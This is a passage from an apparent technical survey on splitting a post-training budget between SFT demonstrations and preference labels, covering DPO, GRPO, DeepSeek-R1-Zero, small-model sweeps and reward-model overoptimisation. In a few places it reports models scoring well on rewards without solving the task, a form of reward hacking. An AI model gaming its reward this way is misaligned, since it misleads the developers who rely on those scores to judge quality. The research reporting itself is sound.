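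The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why a few demonstrations can matter so much. That policy multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose worked solutions earn 0.2 more reward than bare answers (an invented figure) and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the main experiments. The odds of a worked solution then rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

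| Reference policy writes worked solutions | $\beta$ | Best policy writes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.1 | 7% of the time |
| 1% of the time | 0.05 | 36% of the time |
| 50% of the time, after SFT | 0.1 | 88% of the time |

Even after ideal preference training, such a base model would rarely show its working. Halving $\beta$ helps, which is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that lowering it slightly improved results in mathematics, with both 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. Demonstrations are a better remedy because they leave the penalty in place to prevent other damage.

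The way the team built its mathematics pairs suggests another cause. The solutions came from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so in most pairs the winner and the loser were probably both written in steps. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so a feature they share mostly cancels out. DPO also doesn't have to make the winner more likely. Suppose training raises the winner's log-probability by 10 and lowers the loser's by 10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss for that pair is 0.13. If training instead lowers the winner's by 10 and the loser's by 30, the loss is the same, although the model is now less likely to write either solution. SFT's loss, by contrast, falls only when the demonstrated answer becomes more probable.

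This also means that the 0% arm of the mathematics experiment still depended on demonstrations, because someone had to supply 1,000 of them before the preference pairs could be made. A team with no demonstrations would have had to compare the base model's own answers, many of which were only a number, and might well have done worse.

### When demonstrations and labels have different prices

Raghavendra and colleagues then dropped the assumption that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. Besides the demonstration-to-preference cost ratio of about 2:1 that they had paid for synthetic data, they simulated ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 1:1 and 1:5 for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following. SFT alone was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a preference pair, as in the 1:5 case. Otherwise, it was better to start with some SFT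 and then use mostly preference data.

The team simulated the other ratios by rescaling its existing results, so the experiment shows how prices affect the cost of a given dataset. The datasets of 5,000 and 20,000 examples are useful to compare because they produced similar models. The table lists the cost of each, using the price of one preference label as the unit.

| Price of a demonstration to a label | Cost of 5,000 examples, 25% SFT | SFT share of that cost, in money | Cost of 20,000 examples, 75% SFT | How many times dearer |
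|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 16,250 | 77% | 155,000 | 9.5 |
| 5:1 | 10,000 | 63% | 80,000 | 8 |
| 2:1 | 6,250 | 40% | 35,000 | 5.6 |
| 1:1 | 5,000 | 25% | 20,000 | 4 |
| 1:5 | 4,000 | 6% | 8,000 | 2 |

The smaller dataset is cheaper at every price ratio. But the advice to "spend more on preference data" becomes misleading when demonstrations are expensive. At 10:1, where a demonstration costs ten times as much as a label, most of the money for even the smaller dataset goes to demonstrations. That may not be the best use of the money, and the 10% and 1% runs suggest trying a smaller share of demonstrations first. At the 10:1 ratio, cutting the demonstrations from 1,250 to 500 would free enough money for 7,500 more labels.

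### How far the result reaches

The five shares leave a wide gap between 0 and 25%, where the best split probably lies for many large budgets. Only the runs at 10,000 examples included shares in that range, and only on two tasks. If demonstrations serve mainly to establish a way of answering, the target should be a fixed number of them, and their share should shrink as the budget grows. For example, 1,000 demonstrations make up 10% of a budget of 10,000 examples but 1% of a budget of 100,000. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, since no run used more than 20,000 examples.

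Training for one task at a time also makes the number hard to apply to a general assistant. A model might learn habits from step-by-step mathematics demonstrations that help with physics, in which case a team needs fewer demonstrations per task, but it might also learn habits that make its casual conversation worse. Wang and colleagues point out that the training data closely resembled the test in both their own work and that of Raghavendra and colleagues, and that results are less predictable when it doesn't.

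In mathematics, synthetic labels probably made preference data look more effective than human labels would have. GPT-4o had the correct answer in its prompt when it scored each solution, so its labels must have been far more consistent than the judgements of OpenAI's contractors. For helpfulness, people supplied the ratings, but the team paired the best-rated answer with the worst-rated one, which also gives cleaner labels than a buyer should expect. Summarisation is the most reassuring case because it used ordinary human comparisons and showed the same broad pattern, although GPT-4o decided which summaries were better in the final test.

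The synthetic demonstrations are a smaller concern, because performance rose similarly with more data in models trained on the original human-written GSM8K solutions and in separate models trained on GPT-4o's.

Perhaps the biggest limitation is that DPO and KTO learned from fixed answers that the model in training had not written, whereas in policy optimisation the model can discover a good answer and be rewarded for it. Wang and colleagues tested the same five shares with a policy optimisation algorithm and again found that many splits came close to the best. They left the 0% share out of their DPO experiments on prices because it consistently did worse than the others. However, the most famous result on training without demonstrations suggests the opposite.

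### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without SFT. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and went straight to policy optimisation on problems with checkable answers. Simple rules gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

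The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows what the base model had to be able to do already. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers are equally bad, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

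A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, that chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the computing is wasted. Demonstrations are one way to raise a success rate that is too low for learning to start.

DeepSeek-V3-Base didn't need demonstrations. It has 671 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues say its pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. In effect, it had already seen many demonstrations that the project didn't have to buy. The prompt also told the model to reason before answering, and the reward for correct tags taught it the format. Llama 3.1 8B started out much weaker and had only a fixed set of pairs to learn from.

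R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore went back to the base model and first trained it on thousands of demonstrations of readable, conversational reasoning. The scores they reported after each training stage give an idea of how the demonstrations affected performance. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a model to estimate which answers people would prefer.

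| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy optimisation only (R1-Zero) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Thousands of demonstrations | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| The same, then policy optimisation on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| The same, then more SFT and policy optimisation (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The demonstrations helped a lot with following instructions and with the style of answer that people like, but not with reasoning. Even after policy optimisation, the model that began with demonstrations still scored below R1-Zero on both the mathematics and the science test. Some of that gap may come from an extra reward for sticking to one language, which Guo and colleagues found slightly lowered performance.

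R1-Zero implies that a model can be trained to answer correctly without demonstrations, provided that the base model sometimes succeeds and a program can recognise success. DeepSeek still had to pay for questions with known answers and for the computing to generate more than five million answers. Its training schedule of 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 1.6 passes through the data, implies about 208,000 questions. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, the developers used human annotation to create demonstrations and kept policy optimisation short.

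Later experiments disagree about whether to skip SFT. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that Mistral-Small-24B did best without any. The paper first trained the model on OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of general-purpose demonstrations, and then ran identical reinforcement learning from several saved versions. Versions that had received more SFT did worse after reinforcement learning, and even 10 steps of SFT, or about 5,000 examples, did some harm. These were not demonstrations of the skill that the reinforcement learning was meant to improve, so the result is stronger evidence against buying the wrong demonstrations than against buying too many.

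By contrast, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning could hardly converge without SFT, because the base model followed the task so badly that almost every answer scored near the bottom. In some runs the reward rose while the success rate stayed low, which means the model was scoring well without solving the task.

Research agents, which search the web over many steps, are an intermediate case. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), about half of the systems it covers skip SFT, while developers of the rest report faster and steadier training with it. The benefit is clearest for long tasks that a model almost never completes by luck. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since a prompt provides no training signal when every sampled answer fails. Before buying demonstrations for a checkable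 task, a team should sample a few dozen answers per prompt from the base model and count how often at least one succeeds. If most prompts yield a success, the remaining reasons to buy demonstrations are readability and style.

### When to stop SFT

A team that does use SFT has to decide how much to do. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that the version of the model that scores best on a test is often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, SFT pulled the model too far from the base model's range of answers before the usual signs of overfitting appeared. They call this distributional forgetting.

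They recommend stopping when the model's answers are most diverse. One measure of diversity is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and close to zero when it is almost certain of one. Another is self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's answers overlap in wording. Stopping at peak diversity gave better results after reinforcement learning than stopping at the best test score. Li and colleagues improved on this with a modified SFT loss that limits how far the model drifts while it learns new patterns.

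Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *When RL Fails after SFT* that the test score can be misleading. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics demonstrations and compared it after 2 and 32 passes through the data.

| | After 2 passes | After 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Correct on the first attempt (MATH-500) | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Correct at least once in several attempts | 30.5% | 27.0% |

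The model with 32 passes had the highest first-attempt accuracy, but it gained much less from the later reinforcement learning than the model with 2 passes. It put so much probability on a few answers that extra attempts, which reinforcement learning relies on, helped it less. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same reversal, in which models that were stronger after SFT ended up well behind weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning.

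These results don't directly show that a team should buy fewer demonstrations. Both versions in the comparison above trained on the same demonstrations and differed only in the number of passes. As Wang and colleagues note, Li and colleagues choose when to stop training on a fixed set of demonstrations, not how large that set should be. Stopping early saves annotation money only if diversity peaks before the model has seen every demonstration once, because only then do some go unused.

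Running SFT for too long could still explain why 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs did no better than a quarter as much data. With two passes through each set, the model in the larger run trained on twelve times as many demonstrations before DPO began. This is a guess, because Raghavendra and colleagues did not report entropy. Overlong SFT may also harm DPO less than it harms reinforcement learning, since DPO uses answers from a fixed dataset.

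It makes sense to buy demonstrations in instalments. A team with a budget of 10,000 examples could order 500 demonstrations, train on them, and sample answers to prompts the model hasn't seen. If many answers still ignore the format or miss the point of the request, the team should order another 500. If nearly all are usable and entropy has started to fall, it should spend the rest of the money on preference labels. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) recommends a similar entropy check before reinforcement learning, since it uses almost no compute compared with a failed run. But the check is only a screen. Liu, Liu and colleagues observe that developers often still have to start reinforcement learning from several saved versions to find out which one works, so the budget should leave room for those trials.

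## Finding the split with small test models

To try several splits on the model it plans to release, a team has to train that model several times. Wang and colleagues tested whether a much smaller model from the same family could be used instead. They trained Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on budgets of up to about 15,000 examples, using the same four tasks and five SFT shares as Raghavendra and colleagues.

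The data also came largely from the same sources, with human labels for summarisation and helpfulness and synthetic labels for the other two tasks. The tests were more automated, with summaries scored by how closely their wording matched a reference and helpfulness scored by a small reward model.

Most runs used DPO for the second stage. Others used GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which was later used to train DeepSeek-R1. The GRPO runs needed only prompts and a way to score the answers, not preference labels.

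### The near-optimal region

Several splits often score almost the same, and then a little noise decides which one looks best. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a near-optimal region, the set of splits whose results lie within a stated tolerance of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, q : F(q) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{q'} F(q') \Big\}$$

Here $q$ is the SFT share, counted in examples, $F(q)$ is the finished model's score with that share, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the region contains every tested split that scores at least 95% of the best score. The following scores are invented and assume a budget of 10,000 examples.

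| SFT share, in examples | Small model (invented) | Large model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41 | 62 |
| 25% | 58 | 80 |
| 50% | 60 | 78 |
| 75% | 56 | 71 |
| 100% | 51 | 66 |

The small model's best score is 60. A 5% tolerance sets the minimum score at 57, which the 25% and 50% shares meet. A 10% tolerance lowers the minimum to 54, so the 75% share also qualifies. The width of the region of qualifying shares is the distance between its lowest and highest shares, so it covers 25% of the possible range at the 5% tolerance and 50% at the 10% tolerance.

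To measure whether a small model's region is any use for a large one, the team calculated how much of it survives:

$$T_\varepsilon = \frac{|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon^{\text{small}} \cap \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon^{\text{large}}|}{|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon^{\text{small}}|}$$

Transfer is the number of shares that are near-optimal for both models divided by the number that are near-optimal for the small one. In the invented table, the large model's near-optimal region is 25% to 50% at both the 5% and 10% tolerances. Transfer is 1 at 5% but two thirds at 10%, where the 75% share is near-optimal only for the small model. With no tolerance, transfer is 0 because the two models have different best shares.

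In the real experiments with the Llama 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B models, the region at 10% tolerance covered 55 to 75% of the possible splits on most tasks. With five shares, each budget's width is a multiple of 25%, so the values in between are averages over several budgets. Regions carried over from small models to large ones more reliably than exact best splits did, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family. The GRPO runs showed the same pattern with more fluctuation, as did a finer grid of nine shares, which the team tried on mathematics and summarisation.

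Some of this transfer would happen by chance when many shares are near-optimal. If four of the five shares are near-optimal for the large model, a share picked at random will be one of them 80% of the time.

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau in models trained to predict what proteins do. They divided 20,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning with an automatic reward. The scores run from 0 to 1.

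| SFT share, in examples | Species seen in training | Species held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.32 |

At 5% tolerance, the region runs from 20 to 60% for familiar species and from 20 to 50% for new ones. The plateau drops steeply on both sides, so a wide region does not justify leaving out a stage.

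### The three-step procedure

Wang and colleagues turn their results into a recipe:

1. Train the smallest model in the family at each of the five shares, using the full budget each time.
2. Choose a tolerance. They recommend 5 to 10%.
3. Find the lowest and highest shares within that tolerance and take the midpoint. If the final run has to use one of the tested shares, take the nearest.

In the invented table, the small model's region at 5% tolerance runs from 25 to 50% demonstrations. The midpoint is 37.5%, so the team would buy 3,750 demonstrations and 6,250 preference pairs. At 10% tolerance the midpoint is 50%, which gives the large model a score of 78, compared with its best of 80. The upper edge of that region would have given it 71, which is 11% below the best. The midpoint leaves room for the region to shift a little between models.

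The team checked the procedure against its existing runs on Llama and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On the larger model, the recommended share met a 5% tolerance in 94.3% of cases and a 10% tolerance in 97.1%. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but the smallest number that fits both percentages is 35, which would mean two failures at 5% and one at 10%. The cases share models and training data, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials.

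A comparison with always choosing 50% is more informative, because it shows what the small model adds. The table gives the proportion of cases in which each method chose a split in the larger model's region.

| Task and family | Small model, 5% tolerance | Always 50%, 5% tolerance | Small model, 10% tolerance | Always 50%, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 95% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
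| Instruction following, Llama | 95% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

An even split is often good enough at 10% tolerance, but at 5% it usually fails on the Llama tasks. In that case, using a small model to find the split is well worth it.

However, the recipe saves computing, not annotation. With 10,000 examples per run, five runs on a 1-billion-parameter model take about 100 GPU-minutes, or $2.10 at the rental price Wang and colleagues use. One run on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about the same. Sweeping all five shares on the larger model would take about 500 minutes, so sweeping on the small model and then training the larger one once saves about 300 minutes, worth about $6. But the sweep needs 10,000 demonstrations for the 100% run and 10,000 preference pairs for the 0% run, twice the budget it is supposed to divide. Without those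 two runs, it would still need 7,500 of each.

This didn't matter to Wang and colleagues, who used public datasets. A team that pays people for its data could run the sweep on a similar public dataset, though the experiments don't show whether the region would carry over to the team's own data.

The team could also run the sweep at a third of its budget. If it can buy 15,000 examples at equal prices, it would start with 3,750 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs, enough to test demonstration shares of 25, 50 and 75% at a budget of 5,000 examples. Half the money would remain, and the team could still choose any final share from 25 to 75%. Larger budgets tend to favour preference data, so the team should probably then choose a demonstration share somewhat below the midpoint.

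### When demonstrations and labels have different prices

Wang and colleagues repeated the DPO analysis with demonstrations costing 1, 2, 5 and 10 times as much as preference pairs, dividing money instead of examples. They worked mainly on mathematics with the Llama models and found the same trends on summarisation. The near-optimal region generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, and regions still transferred well from small models to large ones.

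The table shows what the shares buy with a budget that would cover 10,000 preference pairs if it were all spent on pairs. Each cell gives demonstrations first and pairs second.

| Price of a demonstration to a pair | 25% of the money on SFT | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 + 7,500 | 10,000 + 5,000 | 15,000 + 2,500 |
| 1 | 2,500 + 7,500 | 5,000 + 5,000 | 7,500 + 2,500 |
| 2 | 1,250 + 7,500 | 2,500 + 5,000 | 3,750 + 2,500 |
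| 5 | 500 + 7,500 | 1,000 + 5,000 | 1,500 + 2,500 |
| 10 | 250 + 7,500 | 500 + 5,000 | 750 + 2,500 |

At a price ratio of 10, raising demonstrations from 25% to 75% of the budget adds 500 demonstrations and gives up 5,000 pairs. If the score hardly changes, a demonstration is worth roughly ten pairs over that range. A team should expect a flat region like this when prices match the value of the data, because an extra dollar then brings a similar gain in either stage. If this explanation is right, the wide flat regions at high price ratios partly reflect how useful demonstrations are in mathematics, and they might not appear in a task where demonstrations help less.

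The result for a ratio of 0.5 fits this. Wang and colleagues included that ratio to represent a team that counts only GPU time, which makes DPO the more expensive stage. For mathematics, the region shrank to a single share for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, even at 10% tolerance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it covered 13% of the range at 5% tolerance and 25% at 10%. The best share was the same at every model size, so tests on the small model still found the right share, but a team that ignored those tests would have had very little room for error.

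### How a wide region can hide a large waste

A wide range of splits can score nearly the same even when a good split needs much less data than a bad one, because scores often rise slowly as data is added. Raghavendra and colleagues found that 5,000 well-divided examples could match 20,000 badly divided ones.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that accuracy after SFT follows a power law, $F \propto D^{p}$, where $D$ is the number of examples. (They write the exponent $p$ as $1/b$.) Suppose the same form holds for the whole budget at a good split. A bad split that loses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the score then gives the same result as a good split with less data, and the ratio between the two amounts of data is:

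$$m = (1-\varepsilon)^{-1/p}$$

The smaller the exponent, the more data a given loss is worth.

| Exponent $p$ | Doubling the data raises the score by | A 5% loss equals this multiple of the data | A 10% loss equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14.9% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 5.5 | 33.5 |

With an exponent of 0.05, going from 5,000 to 20,000 examples at a good split raises the score by 7.2%. If 20,000 examples at a bad split only match the original 5,000, the bad split scores 6.7% below the good one at the same budget. The bad split is then inside the near-optimal region at 10% tolerance, even though it wastes three quarters of the data.

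Exponents this small are realistic. When Fesser and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on protein demonstrations, its score on new species was 0.291 with 8,000 examples and 0.308 with 20,000. The score with the smaller dataset was 5.5% lower, so at that point making up a drop of about 5% took two and a half times the data. These are single runs, and scores between those two dataset sizes went down as well as up, but the slow rise is typical. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an earlier scaling law in which fine-tuning loss improves far more steeply with model size than with the number of examples.

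The split matters more to a team that is willing to spend less than its full budget, because a better split may let it reach the same score for a fraction of the price. A team that will spend the whole budget regardless gains a few percent from a better split. To estimate the possible savings, a team can repeat the small-model sweep at half the budget, which needs no new labels. If the best split at half the budget scores as well as a poor split at the full budget, choosing the best split saves half the money.

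Another drawback of percentages of the total score is that they credit training with what the model could already do. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on Qwen 2.5 models that had already learned to follow instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.8% on GSM8K before further training, 76.4% after SFT on the dataset's own solutions and 83.9% after DPO on pairs made from the model's own answers. SFT's score was within 10% of DPO's, but its improvement over the starting model was less than a tenth as large.

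The helpfulness results of Wang and colleagues have the same weakness. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 after it, so a 10% tolerance allows a split to lose about three quarters of the gain. They acknowledge that the wide region may only mean that no split helped much. These scores also come from a reward model, so their zero point is arbitrary. If it were ten points lower, the scores would be 12.0 and 12.3, and the untrained model would be within 3% of the best.

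It is safer to apply the tolerance to the improvement. If $F_0$ is the score before training, the condition becomes:

$$F(q) - F_0 \ge (1-\varepsilon)\big(\max_{q'} F(q') - F_0\big)$$

If the small model in the invented table scored 40 before training, its best gain is 20 points. A 5% tolerance now admits only the 50% share, and a 10% tolerance admits the 25% and 50% shares.

The relative tolerance also partly explains why near-optimal regions widen in larger models. Ten percent of a best score of 60 is 6 points, and ten percent of 80 is 8 points, so a stronger model gets a wider margin even if it is just as sensitive to the split. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving every model in a family the same margin in points. Regions still widened in the Qwen models. The effect was weaker in the Llama models, and in Llama mathematics it reversed, with only one near-optimal share left at 8 billion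 parameters. Near-optimal regions still transferred better than exact best splits in three of the four settings, so the evidence for using small models to find the split is stronger than the evidence that large models tolerate a wider range of splits.

### Where small models can mislead

The midpoint rule assumes that the good shares lie next to one another. They generally did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but not when Fesser and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick the best drug target from five genes, dividing eight passes through the data between SFT and reinforcement learning. On diseases the model had seen in training, one, two, three and eight passes of SFT all came within 5% of the best score, which was 0.86. The midpoint falls between four and five passes, which scored 0.74 and 0.64. When there is a gap between good shares, a team should instead take the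 middle of an unbroken stretch, which here would be two passes. Two passes of SFT also did well on a disease the model hadn't seen, while eight did badly.

Larger models may also need a different split. In Li's experiments, SFT beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters by 54.4% to 49.1%, and again at 3 billion, but lost clearly at 7 billion. Li tested each method alone, not mixtures of the two, and the 3-billion-parameter models lost many marks for formatting. Still, a team that had tested only the smaller models would have chosen the wrong method for the largest. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion about compute rather than annotation, that better pretraining calls for a larger share of reinforcement learning. Both results are reasons to lean towards the lower half of the region when the final model is much stronger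 than the test model.

Even when several options work about equally well for a large model, tests on a small model can favor one that works worse. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports an example from pre-training, where the choice was how many times to repeat the data. A model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 16 passes gave a loss only 0.008 higher than 24, but 36 passes gave a loss 0.139 higher than 24.

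Training settings can also change the answer. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that when developers use small models to choose pre-training data, a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which dataset looked better. Using a very low learning rate for the small models largely fixed this, but nobody has shown that the same remedy works for dividing a budget between SFT and DPO. The results on SFT shares seem fairly robust, since the main trends held when the team doubled the learning rate or trained for fewer passes on instruction following, but most of them rest on one run per setting. Because small models take little compute to train, developers should train them several times with different random samples of the data before trusting a difference of a few percent.

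A more serious limit is that the training data closely match the test, which can make SFT look better than it is. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on between 50,000 and 400,000 mathematics demonstrations. As the number grew, the model's mathematics scores kept rising, but its scores on code, logic, tables and common-sense questions fluctuated and sometimes fell. A team building a general assistant should therefore compare splits on a test that includes tasks unlike the training data.

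When Wang and colleagues added back the noisy results for budgets between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, the trends remained but were weaker, especially for instruction following. Training on so few examples takes little compute, so a team can test the splits directly on the model it plans to release. SFT alone should be one of the splits it tests.

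## How many preference labels a reward model can use

The experiments on splits varied the amount of preference data but mostly not the strength of preference training, and the value of a label depends on both. A better reward model can help only a little if training barely changes the policy. But if training changes the policy a lot using a reward model trained on only a few thousand labels, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A team therefore has to choose the number of labels and the strength of preference training together.

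### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account of this problem. Measuring it with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

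Besides PPO, they used best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the policy at all. The policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation, and the usual formula for the KL divergence is:

$$K_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Picking the best of 16 answers comes to 1.8 nats, and picking the best of 1,000 comes to 5.9.

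One of their prompts is a riddle about something that is full of holes but holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had fallen to -0.34. Single prompts are erratic (out of 30,000 answers the proxy picked a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55), but the averages over many prompts are smooth. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true reward gained follows:

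$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality rises at first and $\gamma$ is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaks at $N = 32$ (2.5 nats), the whole gain is gone by $N = 60{,}000$ (10 nats). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run up to $N = 60{,}000$.

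The same thing happens with real annotators. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that people liked a model's summaries more after light optimisation against a reward model trained on human labels, but less as optimisation continued. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, while an overoptimised policy scores better with the reward model even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks quality. DPO has the same problem, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) study in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

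Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxy reward models were hardly better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 labels brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 labels brought it to 0.655. Repeating old labels therefore helped much less than adding new ones. Above about 2,000 labels, adding more gave higher true rewards and less overoptimisation. But $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ showed no clear trend as the dataset grew, so the results could not be used to predict how much optimisation a given number of labels would support.

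### A law that includes the number of labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, try to fill this gap. They start from a deliberately simple model, in which aligning a policy amounts to picking one answer from a large pool:

1. Every answer in the pool has a true reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
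2. A team picks $M$ pairs of answers without knowing the rewards or the future prompt, and a judge labels each pair.
3. A prompt arrives. Each answer in the pool suits it with probability $p$.
4. The policy sees the labels and the list of suitable answers, and picks one.

The probability $p$ is a crude measure of how much labels collected on some prompts help with others. A base policy that ignores the rewards earns $\mu$ on average. Let $\Delta$ be the extra reward that an informed policy earns, and $K$ the limit on its KL divergence from the base policy. Then:

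$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Suppose a team has 10,000 labels and $p$ is 0.01, so $\log(1+2pM)$ is 5.3. With a KL limit of 3 nats, the policy can gain at most $2.45\sigma$, and more labels would not raise that maximum. With a limit of 10 nats, the number of labels caps the gain at $3.26\sigma$, and loosening the KL limit further would not raise the cap.

### Why the ceiling has this form

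The first half of the proof shows that the KL limit caps the gain, however many labels there are. It uses the standard inequality that the average of any quantity $f$ under a new policy is at most the KL divergence from the old policy plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy.

Take $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. The old policy chooses without seeing the rewards, so its $R$ is just a Gaussian draw, and the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The inequality becomes:

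$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is true for every $t$, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest. That is $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second half shows that the labels cap the gain, however loose the KL limit is. The $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The most a policy can do is choose the best suitable answer among those in the pairs, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of these beats $\mu$, or zero if none does. The largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum, so $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the suitable answers.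 Write $G$ for the Gaussian average from the first half, $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is at least 1. Taking averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,G \le (1+2pM)\,G$$

Jensen's inequality implies that $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is at most the logarithm of the left side. So $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM) + t^2\sigma^2/2$, which is the earlier inequality with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. The same choice of $t$ finishes the proof.

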